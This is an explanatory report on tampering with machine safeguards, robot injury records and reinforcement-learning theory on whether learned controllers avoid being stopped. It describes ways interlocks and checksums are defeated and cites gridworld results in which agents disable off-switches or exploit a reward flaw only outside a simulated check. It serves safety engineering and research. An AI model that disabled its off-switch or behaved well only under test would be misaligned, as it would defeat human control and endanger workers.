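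For an uncoded sensor, the 2013 table requires at least one measure from a list that includes mounting it out of reach, shielding it, hiding it and having the control system test it. For some devices, the table also recommends a plausibility check, in which the control system compares the switch with a second one on the same gate and stops the machine if they disagree. A simpler measure is a start-up test, in which the machine will not start until somebody has opened and closed the gate. Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass* explains that an operator who has taped an actuator in place has to untape it for every test and tape it back afterwards.

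Because a hard enough pull opens an electromagnetic lock without breaking anything, the standard requires a delay, for instance ten minutes, before the machine can run again. The delay is meant to ensure that forcing the lock loses as much time as repairing a broken one.

Designers add such measures only if a motive to tamper remains after sound basic installation. They can judge the motive with a matrix developed by IFA, also available as a web application through IFA's *MaSeM*. It is based on the idea that the incentive depends on what a person would gain by defeating the safeguard. In a simplified, invented row for the castings cell, the task is to free a casting jammed in the gripper. The worker needs to watch the gripper move from close up, but the interlock stops the arm whenever the gate is open. The task is impossible unless the worker defeats the interlock, so the motive is strong.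 The designer could add a mode that limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and lets it move only while the worker holds down a switch. The worker would then gain little by tampering, so a modest physical obstacle may be enough.

### Leaving evidence of tampering

Coding, fixings and trapped keys are tamper-resistant, meaning that they make a safeguard harder to defeat. A tamper-evident design may be no harder to defeat, but tampering with it leaves a trace. For example, a seal across a screw head breaks when somebody turns the screw. The 2006 DGUV study mentions a more drastic version, a switch that tampering would damage, so that nobody could secretly restore it before an inspection.

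Software requires other methods, such as checksums and event logs. A checksum is a short number computed from all the safety settings. The integrator writes it down when the cell goes into service, and a different number later means that somebody has changed a setting. An event log records the time of each stop, reset, muting and change of settings. In the castings cell, where a technician made the safety controller ignore the lowest beams of the light curtain, the checksum would reveal the change and the log would show the weeks of needless stops that led to it.

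Evidence of tampering deters people mainly through the risk of discovery, so somebody has to look at it and care. This is a weakness, since half the safety professionals in a survey knew of managers who were aware of tampering. Evidence is still useful because most of the tampering in the German cases was quick to undo, so an inspector who arrives the next day may find everything in order. European law will also soon require some machines to keep evidence of interventions in their software.

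A broken seal will not deter a learned controller, but engineers who find one can see what the controller has been doing and retrain it. They should keep the log where the controller cannot write to it. An ordinary checksum is also too weak if the controller can edit files. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a person who changes the settings will almost never match the old value by chance. But a program that tried a million versions a second on its own copy would find a match in a little over an hour on average. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

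### What would hold against a robot

Several of these measures depend on human weaknesses. The start-up test works because taping and untaping an actuator is tedious, but tedium does not deter a controller. Training courses and the threat of dismissal have no effect on a policy that outputs joint movements. Hiding a sensor helps less than it does against people, because trial and error can defeat a sensor without locating it. The ten-minute delay may work better. At one casting every ten seconds, the arm loses sixty castings, which should deter a controller as much as a person if the controller's training counts the lost time.

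In other ways a robot arm is easier to guard against than a person. A worker can fetch pliers and walk round the fence, but an arm bolted to the floor has a known reach and only the tools the company gives it, so an installer can put the gate switch where the arm can never touch it. The installer has to count anything the arm might be holding as part of its reach, and a fixing that resists a screwdriver may not survive a blow from a heavy casting. A mobile robot with hands removes most of these advantages, because it could in principle use tape and screwdrivers as people do, however long the job takes.

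Being able to try millions of variations helps a robot less when a trick needs several exact steps. Suppose that removing a switch takes four movements in sequence, that random exploration has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each one, and that the first three bring no reward. The full sequence would then occur about once in 100 million attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, one real arm would need about 32 years. Ten thousand simulated arms would need about 28 hours, but only if the simulation included the switch and its screws, which engineers have little reason to model. Shoving a pallet takes one movement, and the arm already works beside the pallet, so it is far more likely to discover that trick during training.

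A language model's training text may describe ways to defeat interlocks, so the model does not have to find them by chance. *Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, from South Australia's regulator, SafeWork SA, describes a worker who suffered broken ribs in a machine after somebody had overridden the door interlock with a home-made metal key. Random movement would almost never produce such a key, but a model could suggest making one. It could also use information meant for technicians. In ten of the German cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means of tampering, such as a code or a key, with the machine. If a four-digit code protects the safety settings, a program that tries one code a second can try all 10,000 in under three hours, unless the controller locks after a few wrong attempts.

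Trapped keys probably resist defeat best, because they depend on where a physical object is. While the worker has the only personnel key in a pocket, computing alone cannot release the key that restores power. Highly coded tags also resist an arm that cannot imitate a radio signal. Plausibility checks work if the two sensors measure different things and the robot cannot satisfy both at once.

However, ISO 14119 covers interlocks on guards, and a learning robot may have more to gain from defeating a light curtain. People mostly leave light curtains alone because the curtains rarely interrupt their work, but an arm working close to one can trip it many times a shift. Coding would also fail to protect the muting sensors in the castings cell. If the sensors responded only to a tagged pallet, the arm could push a tagged pallet against them, just as people leave the genuine actuator in the switch,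 the most common method in the German cases. A plausibility check would work better, such as allowing muting only while the conveyor is running.

### Removing the motive

DGUV's explanation of tampering applies to learning robots more easily than most of the hardware does, because reinforcement learning takes its name from the same psychology. ISO advises designing the machine so that operators lose nothing by working with the safeguard. The equivalent for a learned controller is a reward that a stop does not reduce.

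In the castings cell, where the arm loses six points for a one-minute stop, an engineer could credit the controller six points for each such stop during training, so that it would gain nothing by avoiding them. With a credit of five points, the controller would still score higher by avoiding stops, and with seven it would score higher by tripping the curtain on purpose. Theorists have worked out more exactly when such compensation leaves a learner indifferent. The 2006 report also recommends that a machine should not be able to work faster with its safeguard disabled. In training, this would mean giving no points for castings stacked while the curtain is muted and no pallet is due.

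The analogy between operators and learned controllers has limits. Engineers know a controller's reward exactly because they wrote it, but they cannot tell from the reward which tricks would raise it. They have to ask operators what they want, and the answers in the surveys led directly to remedies such as better windows and slower operating modes. Operators also have a reason to keep a safeguard working, even if they underestimate the danger, because they are the ones who get hurt. A controller has no such reason unless the engineers put one into its training, so nothing offsets a small mistake in the reward. Adjusting the reward also will not help with a language model that tampers because of how somebody worded a request.

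The surveys apply directly to people who work around a learning robot. When DGUV asked which tasks most often lead to tampering, 63 percent of respondents named finding and clearing faults. If retraining raises the number of stops in the castings cell from five a shift to twenty, workers have more reason to defeat the curtain, even though the hardware is the same. A designer who filled in IFA's matrix before the retraining would have rated that motive too low. The company can avoid this by counting stops in the event log and repeating the assessment whenever the number rises.

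## What accident investigations show

In the German surveys, people most often defeated safeguards to find and clear faults. The same kind of work recurs in records of deaths caused by robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years by searching the American census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot". In 32 of them, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, 12 of which involved freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

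Nobody knows how many of the 41 died inside a guarded space. Ten of the descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain, but Layne treats that as a minimum because many descriptions are short. The share of descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second, though fuller record-keeping may explain much of the rise.

### What the injury counts include

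Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mainly resulted in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly resulted in broken legs and feet.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of 1,076 claims that involved a robot. Many had little to do with a moving arm. About a fifth were strains and similar injuries, for instance from lifting parts, and in at least 202 the robot had no power. The researchers could determine that the robot was inside a cage in 150 claims and outside one in 336, but they could not tell in the other 590.

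Claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues think newer safety standards may have contributed. They could not calculate a rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and the data exclude most very large employers, which insure themselves. American deaths stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period. But factories worldwide installed about 50,000 robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. This is encouraging about conventional safeguards, but most of the robots in Layne's cases appear to have been traditional industrial ones.

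The counts also depend on whether someone entered the right keyword. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. They include a death from natural causes but omit a February 2019 case in which a robotic arm ruptured a worker's intestines.

### People inside the fence

Individual cases show how safeguards fail better than counts do, though even a long court case can leave the main question open. Robert Williams died in January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where an automated system built by Litton stored and fetched parts. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he had gone up to the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*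 recounts his family's claim that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury found Litton negligent and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting fault.

Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had agreed to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, and had let Williams in with the system off. If that is true, the first known robot death in the United States involved a safeguard that people were not using, but the courts never decided whether it was. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that Litton could not recover from Ford on this basis even if the allegation was true, because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss and the family had sued Litton over Litton's own negligence.

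In the next American death on record, in July 1984, an operator with 15 years' experience approached a working robot that took castings out of a die-casting machine, and its rear end pinned him against a pole. A rail with an interlocked gate surrounded the robot, but the rail had openings, according to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* (1984). The operator's employer had trained him not to enter, but colleagues had seen him do it before. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, adds that he wanted to clear scrap metal from the floor and apparently thought the back of the robot was safe. She also describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker who climbed over the fence around his robot. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power.

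Twenty years later, a robot killed a worker inside another cell, and investigators found the cell's gates closed. The OSHA record, reproduced by SafetyNow, suggests that the worker either climbed the fence or crawled through the gaps where a conveyor carried products out.

In these cases the gate interlock may well have been working properly. The person got in through a gap it did not cover, which is one of the four routes of defeat. A robot can also reach out through such a gap, for example a conveyor opening large enough for a worker to crawl through, unless a limiting device holds the arm back.

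### A closed door with somebody behind it

Other workers entered in the intended way and were hurt because the robot restarted. On 5 February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser went into a machine and closed the interlocked door. According to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, part of a public register of robot incidents, the arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, an injury missing from OSHA's keyword list. The summary does not explain why the worker closed the door or how the arm came to move. An interlock of this kind detects whether the door is closed, but not whether the worker is inside.

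A similar death occurred on 2 December 2024. When an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, the entrance sensors correctly stopped the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a coworker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing anyone was inside.

The usual protection against this is lockout, in which the worker switches off the machine's energy supply and secures the switch with a personal padlock. OSHA's *Case Study 2* explains why the agency does not accept a gate interlock as a substitute. At a General Motors parts plant, opening the gate turned off the robots' energy sources but did not isolate them. A worker went in to free a jammed robot arm and tripped an electric eye while freeing it. The robot arm cycled, struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease.

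General Motors argued that the robot could not move once the gate was open, and that anyone inside would have ample warning of a restart because someone first had to close the gate and press several buttons. A federal appeals court agreed that these steps gave enough warning and that the lockout rule therefore did not apply. OSHA still holds that the rule covered the work. Whichever reading of the rule is right, the injury supports OSHA's engineering point, because the arm moved without the warning the company relied on.

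Clearing faults is very dangerous, partly because the fault is often what keeps the robot still. The program is waiting for a part to arrive or a sensor to clear, and the person who frees the jam triggers the signal that restarts the robot. Layne describes a worker who died while removing debris from a laser-guided forklift, which started up again and crushed him. The danger exists whether the controller learned its behaviour or follows a fixed program, and isolating the power removes it in both cases.

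People also protect themselves by learning a robot's habits, and this protection does depend on the controller. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, then had the operator restart them to check the repair. According to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker watched two complete cycles without incident, then stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture for holding parts, where a probe pierced the skull.

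Nobody knows what the worker was thinking. Two identical cycles would have been a fair guide to what the robots would do next, but they were not enough to keep the worker safe, even with machines that repeat the same movements. A learned controller may do something different in the third cycle because a casting lies at a slightly different angle, or because the company retrained the controller overnight. The area behind the robot, which the operator in 1984 apparently thought was safe, may also be safe under one version of a policy and not under the next. Experienced workers who move from conventional cells to cells with learned controllers may therefore be at particular risk, though none of these injury statistics would show it.

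The remedy is to keep people out of a powered cell, however familiar its robot seems, but companies do not always accept the lost production. After a robot crushed a temporary worker at Ajin USA, a car parts supplier, OSHA cited the company for wilfully letting workers enter a robot cell without shutting it down. ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot* quotes OSHA as saying the supplier had apparently cut corners to meet its customers' production targets.

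### Software in place of interlocks

The best-documented accidents with a machine whose designers had replaced interlocks with software are those of the Therac-25, which treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from documents. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation, so information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software is incomplete.

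The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat a patient with a beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to prevent this. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the designers of the Therac-25 removed many of these interlocks and relied almost entirely on software for safety.

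Leveson and Turner describe two software faults. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the program could miss the correction and leave parts of the machine set for different treatments. The other fault was in the check on the turntable's position. The program recorded that a check was needed by adding one to a one-byte variable on each pass through a set-up routine. One byte can hold only 256 values, so the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass, and zero meant that no check was needed. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable out of place.

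The older Therac-20 had a related editing fault in its software. BTW Media describes how the fault could trip fuses or breakers, but independent circuits kept the beam off. Comparing it with the Therac-25 is about as close to an experiment as accident evidence gets, because the two machines had similar software mistakes but different hardware. The manufacturer's eventual repairs to the Therac-25 also added hardware protection, including a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner call this circuit an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

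Frequent stops also made operators less cautious. The Therac-25 often paused with a cryptic error message, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at one clinic saw around 40 such malfunctions on some days.

None of this software learned. The Therac-25 accidents therefore show what can happen when a complicated program has no independent interlock to back it up, but not how a program that searches for gaps would behave. The turntable fault depended on a chance coincidence of timing, and nothing in the software made that coincidence more likely after it had happened once. A robot that was still learning could come to repeat such a fault if doing so earned it reward.

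A company could also repeat the mistake while keeping what looks like a hardware backup. In *The Therac-25*, a later look back at the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Flawless code would not be enough either. Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25's coding errors as unusual, because most accidents involving computers come from incomplete requirements. A learned controller's requirements include the reward and the situations engineers chose for training.

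### A safeguard switched off for the automation

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by the ride company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Volvo had built it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup disabled that braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board described what followed in its 2019 report.

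Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then held back from braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in that delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone.

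The engineers had practical reasons for disabling Volvo's braking. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two could interfere with each other, and the car's brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Switching off the braking was easier than resolving the conflict, but the conflict could have been resolved. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to a different frequency and left Volvo's braking on while its software drove.

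Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own automatic braking active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and a simulation cannot establish what would have happened that night. The Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

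This is the clearest of these cases of people removing a safeguard because it interfered with automation. Emergency braking in a car is a driver's aid, not a safety-rated interlock, so the case does not show that a factory would disconnect its contactors. It does show how reasonable such a step can look to the people who take it. The technician in the castings cell who makes the light curtain ignore its lowest beams at least knows they are bending a rule. An integrator who finds that a new vision system interferes with the curtain might turn the curtain off as a design decision and record it as a compatibility fix. A checksum on the safety settings would not reveal the change, because the integrator would calculate it afterward.

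The old safeguard was disconnected because people had decided in advance to do so, not because of anything the software had learned. They assumed that the new system and the person at the wheel would together do the safeguard's work, but both failed within the same few seconds.

### Looking for a learned controller that defeated its interlock

Many humanoid robots use learned controllers, and their makers want them to work near people. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were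 false.

A complaint is one side's account, not a finding. Even if everything in this one is true, the damaged refrigerator is evidence only that the robot could strike hard and that something went wrong with it, not that it bypassed a safeguard or that there was a safety-rated interlock to bypass.

No public record appears to describe a learned controller defeating a safety-rated interlock in service. The known examples of learning systems bypassing a safeguard come from laboratories and simulations. In the cases above, people went through gaps in the fence, closed a door behind themselves, restarted a robot with somebody inside its enclosure, or disabled a safeguard during design.

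How much comfort to take from this depends on two numbers that nobody has, namely how long such robots have been running and what share of cases would reach a public record. Suppose that learned controllers have run for n robot-years and that a fraction p of all defeats gets recorded. If the records contain none, then with 95 percent confidence the true rate is below roughly

3 / (p × n)

defeats per robot-year. To take invented figures, let 10,000 robots run for a year. If every defeat were recorded, an empty record would put the rate below one in 3,300 robot-years, which would be impressive. If only one defeat in a hundred were recorded, the limit would be one in 33 robot-years. A safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously no more than about once in 114 years, so an empty record would be compatible with a defeat rate more than three times as high.

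These records probably capture only a small fraction of cases, because nearly every record begins with an injury. If the arm in the castings cell spends a month muting its light curtain with a pallet and nobody walks in, no one gets hurt, so no one fills in a form. Companies may note such near misses in their own logs, if they notice them at all, but they have little reason to publish them.

An injury might not reveal the cause either. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* notes that robot injuries have no standard classification code and that the data systems lack detail on how incidents happened. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven types, including unexpected activation, faulty commands and sensor errors. If the arm hit somebody while the curtain was muted, an investigator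 could reasonably file the accident under any of these. The summary would probably record that a robotic arm struck an employee but omit whether the arm followed a fixed program or a trained policy.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number. That would not be enough for a learning robot, because two arms of the same model can run different policies, and an arm's policy can change every week. An investigator would also need the controller's version, the date it was last retrained, and the safety controller's log of stops and mutings. A well-run cell already has most of this information, but the company has to save it before the next update overwrites it.

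## When learning gives a controller a reason to avoid being stopped

Accident records could easily fail to show that a learned controller had defeated its interlock, but theory can at least show whether ordinary training would encourage a controller to do so. For simple learners, this depends on the training algorithm and on what the training software records when a safeguard stops the robot. Under some methods the controller learns to treat a stop as a loss and will give up some reward to prevent it, while under others it learns as if stops never happened.

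### Stops as changed actions

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, such as "at the conveyor, holding a casting", and a set of actions. It also includes the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

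This model assumes that the robot executes whatever the policy chooses, which is false when a light curtain can stop the arm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, therefore add one more element, the function

P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a safeguard, this is just the policy's own probability of choosing a. With one, the policy may choose "carry on" while the robot executes "halt". They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. It also covers a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the robot act, and damage that makes a joint respond wrongly to commands.

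What a controller learns in such a process depends on the quantity its training algorithm uses. An evolution strategy tries many slightly different policies, adds up the reward each one collects, and moves towards those with higher totals. These totals include any reward lost to stops, so if preventing a stop raises the total, the best policy by this measure prevents it. Langlois and Everitt call this objective reward maximisation.

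Q-learning works differently. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state, which estimates the reward to come if the robot takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action a little way towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The maximum picks out the best available action even if the safeguard would often prevent the robot from executing it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the table converges to the values it would have if nothing ever changed the robot's actions. A controller that follows the finished table behaves as if nothing could stop it.

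Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of one next action. When a safeguard can override the policy, "virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen and converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action the robot actually executed, so it takes account of later stops that follow from an action, but not of a stop that replaces the action it is choosing now. This puts it between Q-learning and reward maximisation. It may also never converge, because in some processes no policy satisfies its equations.

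The main result comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Orseau and Armstrong imagined a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If training counts the shutdowns as part of the task, the robot has a reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is free of this bias in the long run and that ordinary Sarsa is not, but that changing Sarsa's updates to use the action the policy would have chosen removes the bias. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from temporary interruptions to any change to the agent's action.

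### The arithmetic in the guarded cell

Invented numbers for the cell with the castings show how the algorithms come apart. A fast path past the light curtain earns 10 points a trip. On three trips in ten a casting clips a beam, and the stop costs 6 points, so on average the path is worth

10 − 0.3 × 6 = 8.2

The arm can also disable the curtain's sensor before it sets off. This loses 1 point in time but prevents the stops, so the trip is worth 9 points. If we ignore the discount, "carry on" at the curtain leads to 10 points and "halt" leads to 4.

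| Training method | Value placed on reaching the curtain | Worth with the sensor working | Worth with the sensor disabled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | The average actually collected | 8.2 | 9 | Disables it |
| Q-learning | The better of 10 and 4 | 10 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | The policy's own choice, 10 | 10 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | Seven parts 10 to three parts 4 | 8.2 | 9 | Disables it |

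A learner that counts stops gains from tampering whenever tampering loses it fewer points than it expects to lose from stops. That expected loss is the probability of a stop times the points lost per stop, which here is 1.8 points. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines incentives in a similar way, by how much more a system could achieve if it controlled some part of its surroundings. An engineer can make tampering lose the arm more points, for example by mounting the sensor out of reach, or make each stop lose it fewer. Halving the loss per stop to 3 points reduces the gain from preventing stops to 0.9, which is less than the 1 point the arm loses by tampering, so it no longer has a reason to tamper.

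Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that the possibility of a human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal that a capable agent treats as settled. He adds that this gives the agent an incentive to act only if it can reduce that possibility at a net gain. A robot arm that cannot reach, block or mute any part of the override system therefore has no such incentive.

A reason to avoid stops can sometimes be useful. Suppose there is also a slower path that keeps well clear of the curtain and earns 9.5. The reward maximiser takes it, as a good engineer would want, because 9.5 beats both 9 and 8.2. The Q-learner stays on the fast path, which it values at 10, and sets off the curtain on three trips in ten. Stops that frequent could lead workers to defeat the curtain, even though the controller has no reason to.

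The Q-learner's indifference also depends on the training software recording that the arm executed "halt" when the contactors open. If the software instead stores the command that the policy sent, as training code commonly does, the log shows "carry on" followed by a minute of lost production. The algorithm then treats the stop as something that sometimes happens when the arm carries on. The value of carrying on falls to 8.2, and the Q-learner disables the sensor as well.

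In most robot cells the interlock is separate from the motion program, so the training software won't detect a stop unless an integrator passes it the signal. The signal only has to travel out from the safety controller, so sending it need not give the motion program any influence over the stop. This takes little work, but nothing in the safety standards would prompt anyone to do it.

### What happened on the grids

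*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the off-switch grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. Its route crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. Stepping on a button prevents the interruption but makes the route longer. An interrupted run scores about 140 points less than a successful one, so an agent that takes interrupted runs into account has good reason to spend a few extra steps reaching the button.

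Another grid tests for the opposite mistake. The agent gets a small reward for moving over a bottle of whisky, but most of its moves then become random and it struggles to reach the goal. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both grids. Their main text describes 15 runs and 100 million training steps, although an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
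|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm got one grid right and the other wrong. Both the interruption and the whisky change which actions the agent executes, so an algorithm that ignores one change also ignores the other. The result for virtual Sarsa on the off-switch grid is slightly less certain because individual runs switched back and forth between strategies, probably due to a fixed learning rate.

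In a factory, a controller trained this way may ignore damage that it causes. If the fastest swing gradually ruins a wrist joint, so that the arm no longer moves as commanded, the controller may keep using that swing. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can handle both interruption and damage correctly by treating the interruption as a change of action and the damage as an event in the world. In the castings cell, that would mean logging "halt" when the safety controller reports a stop and logging the policy's own command otherwise. This method does not work for a supervisor who responds to the policy as a whole, because no single action then accounts for the change.

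They tested that kind of supervisor too. Their agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can complete the task properly, which earns 0 points in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn one point more. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

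Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor caught them, for an average of −2.6 points under the test's rules. Empirical Sarsa kept to the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging 0.6. The evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which averages 2.7, compared with 1.8 for doing the task properly in both. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 of its runs.

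The evolution strategy's result is the troubling one for a factory, because that policy would have passed an acceptance test in simulation. The strategy could work only because the agent's state showed whether it was in the simulation, and it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learner arguably preferable, even though it earned the least reward, because an overseer can see from its behaviour that the reward is flawed.

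### Why a search is unlike a random failure

Suppose the castings cell has a gap that random movement would hit once in a million trips, perhaps because a pallet has to touch the muting sensors at exactly the right angle. A fixed program that hit the gap at that rate, moving one casting every ten seconds, would do so about once every 116 days. Each hit would not make the next more likely, and the same is true of random hardware failures.

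Training might run through ten million simulated trips. The probability that none of them finds the gap is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. On average random movement finds it ten times, provided the simulation includes the gap at all.

Reward then makes the accident more likely. Suppose, as a rough guess at how fast training works, that each success doubles the probability of trying the same movement again. The first success takes a million trips on average, the next takes half a million more, and the one after that a quarter of a million. After 20 successes and about two million trips, the arm makes the one-in-a-million movement nearly every time. Once in the factory, it would use the gap up to 8,640 times a day. An engineer who finds such a gap during a review should not treat it as a one-in-a-million risk if the controller will be trained with the gap in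 place.

A learner will come to exploit a gap in the interlock only if doing so increases its reward and works again when the arm repeats the movement. If the only benefit is fewer stops, a Q-learner with a properly kept log will find the gap about as often as any other learner but gain nothing from returning to it. If the gap has another benefit, such as a high swing over the top of the light curtain that is also the shortest way to the rack, all of these algorithms have a reason to use it. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern how a learner responds to being stopped, and the high swing never causes a stop.

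### Robots that are unsure of their goal

Other researchers try to give the robot a reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

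Suppose that a new way of stacking castings is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the good cases and blocks the bad ones. A person who judges correctly only a fraction q of the time makes waiting worth

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

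which is better than acting at once only if q is above 0.6. If the robot is already certain that the action is good, the person can only make things worse, and any chance of a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version: a robot that is uncertain about the sign of the action's value gains by deferring to a fully rational person, and with a less rational one the gain depends on how uncertain the robot is.

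*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns that a robot that is too uncertain asks people so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot needs some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone, though that may not be enough.

The person's judgement is essential, because a switch that operates at random gives the robot no information about whether its action was good, and so no reason to keep the switch. A light curtain falls somewhere between a person's judgement and a random switch. Its stops are good evidence that carrying on would have been harmful if it mostly trips when somebody walks in, but much weaker evidence if it trips twenty times a shift because castings clip the beams. In this model, nuisance stops therefore weaken a robot's reason to respect a safeguard, much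 as they do for people.

The game covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. A bigger obstacle in factories is that an ordinary learned controller treats its written reward as final and has no uncertainty about what the person wants. The game is therefore a proposal for building robots and tells us little about those now in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something closer to an interlock, a shutdown mechanism that operates "outside the agent's reasoning loop". The contactors in the castings cell already work this way, but the arm can reach the muting sensors that can keep them closed.

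### How far the proofs reach

The results on Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite table and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. No robot arm meets these conditions. Six joints with 100 positions each give 10¹² states, before counting speeds or camera images. A simulator running a million steps a second would need more than eleven days to visit each state once.

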